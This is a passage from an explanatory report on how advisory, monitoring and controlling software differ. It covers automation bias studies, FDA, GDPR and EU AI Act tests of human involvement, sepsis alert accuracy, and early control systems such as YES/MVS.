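The ranges depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was also wrong. The list format did worst on both measures, and radiologists who saw it agreed with a wrong top answer far more often than the other radiologists did. However, GPT-4's top answer was wrong on seven of the 20 cases in the list format, five in the single format and four in the reasoning format, so the agreement figures come from a few cases that differed between formats. Some of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning may also come from GPT-4 being right more often in that format. When the researchers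 kept only the cases where its output was right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage of reasoning over the list disappeared.

Other evidence on explanations is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations in 2024, but in their 2026 analysis people gained more from AI that gave explanations. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment, more detailed presentations of the advice changed how often people followed it but did not make them better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

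Telling people afterwards whether the advice was right has clearer support. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with a language model that always argued for the right answer or always for the wrong one. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow the reliable model 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the reliable model 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%. The questions were hard: students in a preliminary study got only 47% right when choosing between two options. Participants could therefore seldom spot the model's errors themselves, and a doctor who never learns what happened to a patient is in a similar position.

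### A person who follows the advice every time

Suppose a nurse accepts 400 of the pump program's suggestions in a row without looking at the patient. The program is still advisory, because the pump's rate changes only when the nurse acts. But the nurse's judgement has no influence, so the patient gets the same treatment as if the program controlled the pump directly, only slightly later.

This doesn't necessarily make their treatment worse. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the AI was right 75% of the time, and participants overrode 28% of its correct advice and 39% of its wrong advice. Because correct advice was three times as common, they introduced about twice as many errors as they could have fixed, so their accuracy was at most 64%. Following the AI every time would have scored 75%.

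The nurse can be held responsible and can refuse if the program suggests something absurd, but how useful that safeguard is depends on whether the nurse would notice. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) uses its title to describe organisations that advertise a "human in the loop" who has no evident effect on decisions, and it urges readers to ask for evidence of an effect. Whether the law treats the program's advice as a decision is a separate question.

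The 400 acceptances aren't enough to show that the nurse has no effect. If the program is right 99 times in 100, a careful nurse would have rejected only about four suggestions, so her record would look almost the same as that of a nurse who accepts everything. A hospital could tell the two apart by mixing a dozen wrong suggestions into a simulated shift and counting how many the nurse rejects, as Dratsch and colleagues did with the mammograms.

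## When the law treats advice as a decision

An organisation can avoid a law that covers only decisions made by machines alone by having an employee click "accept". But a law that covers every program that informs a decision would also cover electronic textbooks. Legislators and courts have therefore set conditions for when a person's involvement in a decision is enough to change whether the law applies.

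US medical device law, EU data protection law and the EU's AI Act each contain such conditions, with different consequences. In the US, the FDA regulates software that fails them as a medical device. EU data protection law forbids certain automated decisions unless an exception applies. Under the AI Act, the conditions determine whether a system counts as high-risk and so carries the heaviest duties.

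### US medical software: can the doctor check the advice?

In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document dated 29 January, gives the agency's reading of the four criteria that such software must meet:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from devices that test samples such as blood, or patterns or signals from devices that measure the body.
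2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It is meant to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them.

The criteria on images and medical information concern the software's input, so careful review of its output doesn't affect whether it meets them. Software that lists possible diagnoses after analysing a scan is a device even if a radiologist checks the list closely. Other cases depend on how often a measurement is taken. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but the readings of a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern. The FDA accepts that the two lie on a continuum. It counts hourly heart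 rate readings as a pattern, but one of its examples of software that isn't a device interprets a hospital patient's daily blood tests and suggests several intravenous fluids.

Whether software meets the criterion on recommendations depends partly on how many options it offers. According to the FDA, the software may inform or influence a professional's judgement but may not replace or direct it. It can list treatments, even in order of priority, but it fails if it gives a single specific diagnosis or treatment, because the agency regards that as a directive. Software that advises patients or their carers also fails, since the statute mentions only health care professionals.

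Under its 2026 guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that recommends a single option, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A program can therefore recommend one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The program is still legally a device, so its maker relies on the FDA continuing not to enforce the rules. This policy no longer applies if the program also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection.

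The preference for lists is based on the assumption that seeing alternatives makes a doctor think harder. In the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, the ranked list did worst, which is weak evidence against this assumption.

Urgency matters because a doctor in a hurry can't check the program's reasoning. The FDA considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to fail the criterion on independent review, and it notes that urgency makes automation bias worse. Several of its examples differ mainly in urgency. A program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can benefit from the concession, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours can't. The FDA also treats software that recommends a course of care for chronic low back pain differently from software that recommends one for acute pain after an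 injury. Software that detects sepsis and alerts a doctor is a device even if it uses only ordinary medical information.

The FDA's 2022 guidance included a limit based on urgency under the criterion on recommendations. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), some critics objected that the statute contains no such limit. The FDA kept the limit but moved it. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, lists urgency as a factor in whether independent review is possible.

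Even without time pressure, a doctor can check advice only if the reasons for it are available. The FDA recommends that developers identify the software's intended users and patients, list its inputs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. The output should also point out missing or unexpected data about the patient. In one of the agency's examples, a program that ranks depression treatments using outcomes from a database of clinical studies is a device because the doctor can't read the full studies or see which ones best match the patient. A similar program for cancer drugs provides the full studies and shows which ones best match, and it isn't a device. That remains true even if the doctor never opens the studies, because the criterion requires only that the doctor be able to check the basis for the advice.

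The infusion pump program would probably fail several criteria, even if it only answered a nurse's questions. Its repeated flow readings look like a pattern, "lower the rate by a fifth" is a single directive, and a patient receiving too much of a drug needs help soon. Offering the nurse three options with reasons would address the directive but not the readings or the urgency. US law would therefore probably regulate the program as a device, even though only the nurse can change the pump's settings.

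### EU data protection: when a credit score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, applies when three conditions hold: there is a decision, it is "based solely on automated processing", and it has legal effects on a person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The word "solely" seems to exclude any process that involves a person, but the EU's highest court greatly narrowed that exclusion in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency.

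A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to show her the data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA gave her her score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU court whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision.

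In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the judges went through the conditions in turn:

- **Decision.** The GDPR doesn't define the word, but its preamble indicates that a decision "may include a measure" that affects someone. The judges considered this broad enough to cover a calculated probability that a person will repay a loan.
- **Solely automated.** SCHUFA's scoring was *profiling*, the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as their reliability or economic situation. Nobody disputed this.
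- **Significant effect.** The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low.

In the SCHUFA case, the EU Court of Justice concluded that producing a credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when the score plays a determining role in whether a bank grants credit. The court examined how the score was produced, and no person took part in calculating it. If it had asked whether the loan refusal was solely automated, a bank employee's involvement might have taken the case outside Article 22.

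The Court of Justice of the European Union also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to give OQ the information about its logic that the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The bank might have to, but it generally wouldn't have that information, so neither company could be made to explain the score that led to the refusal.

As a result, such scoring is forbidden unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The ban applies even if the person hasn't objected. Where the contract or consent exception applies, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

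Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about lenders. The same score could be a decision if banks follow it but only information if they treat it as one factor among many, even though SCHUFA would calculate it the same way. A credit agency therefore can't tell whether Article 22 applies without knowing how its customers use the score.

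It's less clear how the ruling applies when one organisation both runs the program and acts on its output. If a hospital's nurses accept every suggestion from its own program, the hospital can explain both the suggestion and the treatment, so there is no gap between two companies. The point about reliance could still apply, because the program would determine what happens to patients.

Article 22 has not been amended since the judgment. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, the proposal would have moved Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise among member states omitted this change. The Council, which represents their governments, agreed its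 position on 21 October 2026, and the summary in the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* mentions no change to Article 22. Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament also adopts a position (Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe*, 2026).

### The AI Act: does the system influence the outcome?

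Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts some systems from high-risk status, but only for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education and law enforcement. As part of a medical device, the pump program could not qualify for this exemption, because a different part of Article 6 covers AI in regulated products.

A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", in the words quoted by Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?*. The provider must also intend it for at least one of four kinds of task, which ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* lists. A company that is hiring might use AI for each of them:

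| Exempt task | Example in hiring |
|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Putting the contents of every CV into the same table |
| Improving the result of a human activity that is already complete | Correcting the grammar in a recruiter's finished assessment |
| Detecting patterns in decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment | Showing that a recruiter marked this month's applicants more harshly than last month's |
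| A preparatory task for an assessment | Gathering each applicant's certificates in one folder |

Ranking the applicants fits none of these descriptions, even if a recruiter reads every application and makes every choice. It also counts as profiling, because it evaluates how well people are likely to perform at work. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, whichever task it performs. ITPro reports that this exception matters a great deal for recruitment and credit decisions. A program that only puts CVs into a table doesn't evaluate anyone, so it could still be exempt.

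The draft guidelines that the European Commission published on 19 May 2026 give little weight to human involvement because, according to a summary on Mondaq, it changes neither a system's purpose nor the area in which people use it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the Act requires human oversight of every high-risk system anyway. Since that duty comes with the classification, oversight would make little sense as a way to avoid being classified as high-risk. But Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, reads the draft as allowing human involvement to serve as evidence that one of the exemptions applies.

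In the US, a developer can sometimes take software outside the device definition by giving doctors more time and better explanations. Under the Commission's draft, however, the maker of a ranking tool gains nothing by making the ranking easier to check, and would have to give the tool a smaller part in the decision.

The exemptions are also meant to be narrow because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights, according to a passage from the draft quoted by Enzai, an AI governance company. Freshfields, a law firm, adds that a provider can't exempt a high-risk system by splitting it into connected agents. A component can be exempt only if it is truly separate, does purely procedural or preparatory work and doesn't contribute to the high-risk purpose.

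Some affected organisations think the draft puts the duties on the wrong people. In a letter of 23 July 2026, sixteen arbitral institutions, including the International Chamber of Commerce's court of arbitration, warned that it could obscure who is accountable for decisions made with AI. As Mondaq explains, an institution administers a case but a tribunal decides it. SCHUFA similarly argued, without success, that the banks made the decisions, though an arbitral institution doesn't necessarily produce anything that settles a case the way a credit score settles a loan application.

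The consultation on the draft closed the same day, and the Commission does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026. Even a final version would not bind the courts. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that a 2026 amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They were postponed partly because the technical standards that providers need weren't ready. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* adds that systems in service before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that installs a ranking tool in 2026 and doesn't significantly change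 its design could therefore avoid the high-risk duties for years.

### California: what the reviewer has to do

Rules that California's privacy regulator finalised in 2025 cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. For a person's involvement to count, that person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The involvement of a bank clerk who must follow a system's score therefore doesn't count, nor does that of an employee who has the authority to change the decision but accepts every score without reading it.

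### How the tests judge a person's part

None of these tests is satisfied merely because a person stands between the output and its effect. They differ in what else they take into account:

| | Time to check | Alternatives | Understandable reasons | Reliance on the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA criteria | Urgent decisions fail | A single specific answer fails, with a concession if only one is appropriate | The professional must be able to review the basis | The software must not be meant as the primary basis for a decision |
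| Article 22 after SCHUFA | No separate condition | No separate condition | The person affected can ask about the logic, but this doesn't decide whether Article 22 applies | The output plays a determining role |
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | No separate condition | No separate condition | No separate condition | The output must not materially influence the outcome |
| California's rules | No separate condition | The reviewer must consider other relevant information | The reviewer must know how to interpret the output | The reviewer must analyse the output and be able to change the decision |

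Reliance is the only factor that matters in all four. Time, alternatives and reasons mostly help predict it. A doctor with an hour, several options and a readable explanation is less likely to accept an answer blindly than one with a minute and a single instruction. The FDA needs such predictors because a developer has to know whether a product is a device before any hospital uses it. The judges in the SCHUFA case could instead start from a finding about what banks were already doing.

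### The difficulty of judging reliance in advance

One objection is that nobody can observe reliance before people start using a system. A developer may design software for careful review and then sell it to a hospital whose staff have no time for it. The FDA's concession on single recommendations raises a similar problem, because doctors often disagree about whether a patient has only one reasonable option. The National Law Review notes that the guidance doesn't explain how the agency will judge this.

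Evidence gathered afterwards can also mislead. Like the nurse's 400 acceptances, a high refusal rate doesn't show whether banks follow low scores blindly or check each application and agree with the score. The banks' internal rules might show which they do.

Regulators have responded partly by judging what they can examine before a sale. The FDA looks at a program's intended use, its inputs and the information it gives doctors, and advises that some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation. The European Commission's draft starts from the system's purpose, which avoids having to measure the reviewer's influence. This makes a system's classification easier to predict, but a ranking tool can be high-risk even if recruiters mostly ignore it. Providers also decide for themselves whether they qualify for an Article 6(3) exemption, as Freshfields notes,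 so a mistaken or self-serving judgement may go unnoticed until an authority investigates.

The FDA is considering whether to rely more on evidence from actual use for generative AI, an idea it raised in its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, the agency might accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. It also suggests evaluating such devices somewhat as hospitals evaluate and credential doctors. Monitoring, unlike a label, could show how often doctors override a device, but patients would be exposed to any problem before anyone found it.

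The FDA's paper also proposes grading devices on two scales, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. One runs from giving information to acting with full autonomy, and the other from limited to severe consequences if the device is wrong. A chatbot is difficult to place on the first scale because a conversation can begin with general information and end with instructions. Mondaq reports that the FDA also questions whether adding "talk to your doctor" makes information for patients any less directive, since some patients can't recognise a wrong answer and may act on it without calling anyone.

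## Monitoring systems: output that calls for attention

A monitoring system observes a process continuously, compares what it observes with what people expect, and reports only when the difference passes a threshold. Its report may have to reach someone who isn't thinking about the subject, whereas the advice that courts and regulators examine mostly reaches someone who is already making a decision, such as a bank considering a loan.

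The alarm version of the infusion pump program has all of these parts. It reads the flow every few seconds, and the expected state is the rate the doctor ordered. If the threshold is 10% above that rate, a reading 15% too high sets off the alarm, but one 5% too high does not. Unlike the 1983 task of the same name, the monitoring role also requires a person who receives the result and decides what to do.

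An alarm can help a patient nobody is worried about because the patient's condition triggers it, whereas advice on request comes only when someone asks. Unlike a command, an alarm changes nothing until someone responds, but a false alarm still takes a nurse away from another patient to check the pump.

### VM, REACTOR and the demands of real time

The expected state can be hard to define because what counts as normal changes. VM, which Lawrence Fagan developed at Stanford in the late 1970s, interpreted readings from intensive care patients on ventilators. When a patient moved from one stage of breathing support to the next, VM changed its acceptable ranges for measurements such as heart rate and exhaled carbon dioxide. With fixed ranges, a change the doctors made on purpose could have set off an alarm.

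REACTOR, a program from 1982, both monitored a nuclear plant and advised its operators. It compared the plant's instrument readings with those expected in normal operation. If the readings differed, it tried to match the pattern to a known type of accident. If none matched, it looked for equipment that could still perform the necessary safety function, such as cooling the core.

Laffey, Cox and colleagues (1988) surveyed programs of this kind in *Real-Time Knowledge-Based Systems*. Unlike a consultation program, a real-time program had to accept events whenever they happened, handle missing or faulty readings, discard outdated conclusions, and answer by a deadline. A program that usually answers in a second but sometimes takes a minute could respond too late in an emergency, even though it is fast on average. The survey found that most tools for building expert systems weren't designed for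 such work.

Cardoso's *Intelligent Monitoring and Control* adds that the reliability of a program's answers should fall gradually as the time available shrinks. The program must also keep working when the process behaves abnormally, which is when alarms multiply and operators have to separate real faults from false ones while conditions are still changing.

AI systems now also monitor other AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists automated warnings among the tools that can help people oversee AI systems.

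### How many alerts are right

Suppose a program monitors 1,000 hospital patients, 50 of whom (5%) have a serious illness. It flags 40 of the 50 ill patients (80%) and 95 of the 950 healthy ones (10%). Of its 135 alerts, 40, or about 30%, are correct.

The share is low because healthy patients outnumber ill ones by 19 to one, so even a modest error rate among them produces many false alerts. If only 1% of the patients were ill, the same program would produce 8 true alerts and 99 false ones, so only about 7% would be right. A hospital therefore can't assume that alerts will be right as often on its wards as they were elsewhere. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier results in which 5.8% to 54% of sepsis alerts in emergency departments were right.

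Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The middle row below repeats the example above, and the other two rows use invented but plausible rates.

| Threshold | Ill patients flagged | Ill patients missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (flags 90% of the ill, 20% of the healthy) | 45 | 5 | 190 | 19% |
| Middle (80% and 10%) | 40 | 10 | 95 | 30% |
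| High (60% and 4%) | 30 | 20 | 38 | 44% |

Staff who answer many false alerts may start to respond slowly or not at all, which is known as *alarm fatigue*. The low threshold may therefore not be the safest, even if a missed illness is much worse than a wasted check. If staff ignored a third of the alerts at the low threshold, regardless of which were right, only 30 ill patients would get attention. The high threshold would achieve the same with 68 alerts instead of 235, if staff answered all of them.

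### Silence is also an output

In the middle row, the program raises no alert for 865 patients, 10 of whom are ill. A nurse may reasonably be reassured by the lack of an alert and check those patients less often. This is how the errors of omission described earlier arise, and a patient whose illness the program misses could be worse off than on a ward with no program.

It's easy to overrate what the absence of an alert tells you. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* describes a study of a program from Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software. The program checks children in emergency departments for sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs. It missed 64% of cases, and only 3% of its alerts were right. When it gave no alert, the child was free of sepsis 99% of the time. But only 189 of the 166,943 visits involved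 sepsis, so a program that never gave an alert would have been right about 99.9% of the time. The researchers warned that relying on the program to meet screening requirements could create a "false sense of security".

Silence is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the patient is well, that the program missed something, that a sensor has come loose, or that someone has switched off the alarm. A screen that shows the time of the last valid reading would reveal a loose sensor but not an illness the program missed.

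Long periods of silence can also leave people badly prepared for an alarm. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Use of computers to enhance nuclear power plant diagnosis and operator response* (1998) describes a plant that runs well with little or no involvement from its operator. When something goes wrong, a "stressed and ill informed operator" has to make important decisions amid alarm and panic.

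### Epic's sepsis alerts from 2021 to 2026

Epic also makes a sepsis program for adults, which calculates a risk score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted the first version by the time Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). The program gave alerts in 18% of the stays (6,971) but missed 67% of the sepsis cases (1,709 of 2,552). About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The program flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, the group an alert was most likely to help.

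Epic had reported much better results. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes much of the gap to how Epic defined the start of sepsis. Epic used the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so it had built a program to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) supports this concern, reporting that the program did no better than chance on data from before patients had received treatment or tests. An alert that depends on a doctor's existing suspicion is of little use as a monitor, because the doctor is already paying attention.

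Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. At thresholds where each version caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. The new version remained fairly accurate on scores from before any sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. The typical warning came 1.9 to 10.3 hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, depending on the health system.

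These results could somewhat overstate the program's accuracy. The definition of sepsis required a doctor to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert could have been counted as correct partly because it prompted those orders. But Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found similar accuracy when they ran the new version without showing its scores to clinicians, which suggests the effect was small. The comparison by Wong and colleagues also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the program's scores are unreliable then. At the University of Michigan, this excluded 30% of sepsis cases. For those patients, the absence of an alert meant only that the program didn't have enough data.

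The results from Dutta and colleagues also show how changing the threshold would affect a real hospital group. Of 198,494 visits, 5,832 involved sepsis. At a low threshold, the program caught 82% of these cases, and 11% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. At a higher threshold, it caught 60%, and 20% of those flagged had sepsis. The higher threshold would have produced about 23,000 fewer false alarms but missed about 1,300 more cases, or one more missed case for every 18 false alarms avoided.

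Counting each patient once understates the burden on staff, because the program can flag the same patient repeatedly. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found six false alerts for each true one when they counted by patient, but 24 when they checked every hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours. They used Epic's model without local retraining, so a hospital that retrains it might get better results.

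One remedy is to mute further alerts for a while after each one, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the program became barely better than chance at predicting which patients would soon develop sepsis. They suspect that early false alerts triggered mutes that blocked later alerts closer to the onset of sepsis. A nurse using such a program couldn't tell from the silence whether a patient's risk had fallen or alerts were still muted.

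According to Wong and colleagues, more than 100 health care organisations still used the first version in August 2025, so the 2021 findings are still relevant.

### Whether sepsis alerts change treatment

None of these accuracy figures measures whether patients benefit. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies of sepsis alerts and found only three that measured what happened after hospitals started using the alerts.

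Randomised trials have had mixed results. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes one with 598 emergency patients, in which the hospital combined a warning in the patient's record with an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median wait for antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent slightly more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital. In a trial in Thailand, an alert raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, although the median wait fell by only four minutes. But *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* reports a trial in which an alert for septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, made almost no difference. In one group, 39.0% of patients received the early treatment that the researchers were measuring, compared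 with 38.9% in the other.

Part of the explanation may be what staff do after an alert. The message to the pharmacist gave a second person a reason to act, though the trial didn't test the message separately from the warning. The same review describes another alert, for patients who are getting worse, that led a nurse and a doctor to discuss the patient together. Patients just above the alert threshold were 10.4 percentage points less likely to need an escalation in care than those just below it, who should have been about equally ill.

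HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026) reports that the FDA cleared a sepsis warning system from Johns Hopkins University in May 2026. The university credits the system with reducing deaths by nearly 20%, which would be a much larger benefit than the randomised trials have shown. However, a study of the system in five hospitals wasn't randomised, so differences between the patients or their doctors could account for some of the reduction.

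### Alerts that also act

EPES, a cockpit prototype from the 1980s, detected an emergency, warned the pilot and began corrective action. The warning is monitoring, but the correction is control, because it changed the aircraft's behaviour even if the pilot did nothing. Calling the whole program a monitor would hide the correction, which could do more damage by interfering with a healthy aircraft than a false warning could by distracting the pilot. Similarly, if the hospital program in the earlier example started treatment instead of alerting a nurse, its 95 false alerts would become 95 unnecessary treatments.

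If a bank's fraud program detects an unusual payment, sends the bank an alert and blocks the payment automatically, it is controlling the payment, even if the bank calls its output an alert. Although the money stays where it was, the output has an effect because the payment would have gone through without it. A customer's rent might not arrive, for example.

If the program let the payment through and flagged it for an analyst, it would only be monitoring. Many cases could fall between monitoring and automatic action, with the program holding the payment until an analyst decides. The analyst still makes the final decision, but the hold takes effect without anyone's approval and can make a rent payment late if the analyst is away for the weekend.

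## Controlling systems: output that takes effect by default

A controlling system's outputs take effect without anyone having to act on each one, though people may have written its rules, chosen its targets and switched it on. An automatic hold on a payment is a small example, because it stops the payment even when no bank employee is at work.

A stop button doesn't change this, because the output still takes effect if nobody presses it.

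### Sensor, controller and actuator

The closed-loop medical devices described earlier, with their sensor, algorithm and actuator, are an example of what engineers call a control loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, describes a controller that compares the sensor's reading with a *set point*, the desired value, and sends a command to the actuator, such as a valve or motor. The sensor then measures the result, and the loop repeats.

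NIST notes that a typical monitoring system has no direct connection between its sensors and any actuator. A sensor may report that a server room is too hot, but someone in the control centre has to turn on the extra air conditioning. One can therefore often tell monitoring from control by checking whether a person has to act between the sensor and the actuator.

Smith (1970), in *Digital Control of Industrial Processes*, gives the rule that industrial controllers commonly used, in full or in a simpler form. It starts from the error, *e*, which is the set point minus the measured value:

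*m* = *K* × (*e* + *A*/*T*₁ + *T*₂ × *D*) + *m*₀

Here *m* is the command to the actuator and *m*₀ is its starting value. *A* is the error added up over time, and *D* is how fast the error is changing. Engineers choose *K*, *T*₁ and *T*₂, usually by trial and error.

In this example with made-up numbers, a pump delivers a drug to raise a patient's blood pressure. The doctor wants a pressure of 70, the sensor reads 64, and the pump started at 10 ml an hour. The error is 6, so if *K* is 0.5, the first term adds 3 ml an hour. If the error has stayed at 6 for five minutes, *A* is 30, and with *T*₁ at ten minutes the second term adds another 1.5. The third term adds nothing because the error is steady. The controller therefore sets the pump to 14.5 ml an hour, and it will keep raising the rate as long as the pressure stays at 64.

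### Direct and supervisory control

A computer can control this loop in two ways. In *direct digital control*, it calculates the actuator's position, as in the pump example. In *supervisory control*, it determines the set point, and a simpler controller calculates the actuator's position. A supervisory program might raise the target pressure from 70 to 75 when the patient's condition changes, without calculating a pump rate.

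Direct and supervisory control are both controlling if the change takes effect without anyone's approval, but they differ in what happens when the computer fails. According to Smith, engineers normally designed direct control so that every output froze at its last valid value. The pump would keep delivering 14.5 ml an hour whatever happened to the patient's pressure. Under supervisory control only the set point freezes, so the simpler controller keeps correcting the pressure, though perhaps towards an outdated target. Direct control therefore needed better backup, often a complete second set of conventional controllers. A users' workshop concluded that the computer would have to work 99.95% of the time, which allows about four hours of failure a year.

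Many plants combined direct control with set-point adjustment. According to *Control and the Digital Computer* (Bennett, 2002), the first industrial control system based on a digital computer started in March 1959 at Texaco's plant in Port Arthur, Texas. Five of its 14 outputs operated reactor feed valves directly, and the other nine adjusted set points. In November 1962, a soda ash plant at Fleetwood in England began running 98 control loops directly from one computer.

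A system called "supervisory control" isn't always a controlling system. *Process Computer Control Concepts* (1959) describes a computer that calculated figures such as yields and heat balances for an operator, who used them to reset the instruments. The article calls this a supervisory loop closed "through the operator". Under the definition used here, the computer was advisory, because the instruments kept their old settings until the operator changed them.

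The term "supervisor" can also refer to a person. In *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, Sheridan (1984) uses it for someone who gives subgoals to a computer, which then pursues them automatically. Sheridan distinguishes this kind of computer from a decision aid, which answers questions and gives advice. He compares the aid to an organisation's research staff and the controlling computer to its production staff.

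### YES/MVS: automating the computer operator

In the early 1980s, the operators of large computers were part of such a loop. They watched consoles for messages, then typed queries to find out what was wrong and commands to fix it. They also mounted tapes, loaded printers and answered the phone. In 1982, researchers at IBM's Watson Research Center began work on an expert system that could take over the console.

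YES/MVS was named after MVS, the operating system it managed. It received the messages operators normally saw and could send the same queries and commands they could. It watched for hardware errors, failed subsystems, broken links between computers at the site, and a shortage of disk space for waiting jobs. JESQ, the part that dealt with disk space, gave advice during the day and acted at night.

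YES/MVS sent most of its queries to the operating system and repeated them regularly. It couldn't wait for a user's answers as a consultation program does, because MVS kept running and a busy operator might not reply before the disk filled up. It ran on a separate processor so that it would keep working if the computer it managed failed. It also had to check its connection to that computer and report any failure, because the operators might otherwise have assumed it was still monitoring the system.

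Klein describes a demonstration in which disk space ran critically low. JESQ took the main processor offline so that no new jobs could start, then raised a printer's size limit so that large jobs could print. Once 8% of the space was free, it let jobs start again. It then found the main cause, a million-line file that one user had left in the queue. JESQ told the user to remove the file within ten minutes. When the file was still there after that, JESQ copied it to tape and deleted it from the queue. If space had still been critical, it would have moved the file immediately.

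JESQ moved the file because the user did nothing, so this was control, even though the message to the user reads like a request. JESQ left other steps to people. It asked the operator to look at a printer that was offline, because it couldn't detect a paper jam. It also let the operator decide whether to bring the file back, since restoring files automatically might have moved the same one back and forth forever.

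### From advice to control, one command at a time

*YES/MVS: A Continuous Real Time Expert System* (1984), by Griesmer, Hong and colleagues at IBM, describes a program that at first needed an operator's approval for each command. A console displayed the proposed command, and the operator could have YES/MVS issue it, type it personally, or reject it and give a reason. Once staff had certified a type of command, the program issued commands of that type without approval.

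Staff could certify a command by changing its permission, without altering the rule behind it. Klein explains that the rules ran in one part of the software, while the part that managed the operator's display held tables of which commands YES/MVS could send and which it could only recommend. One program could therefore be advisory for some commands and controlling for others at the same time.

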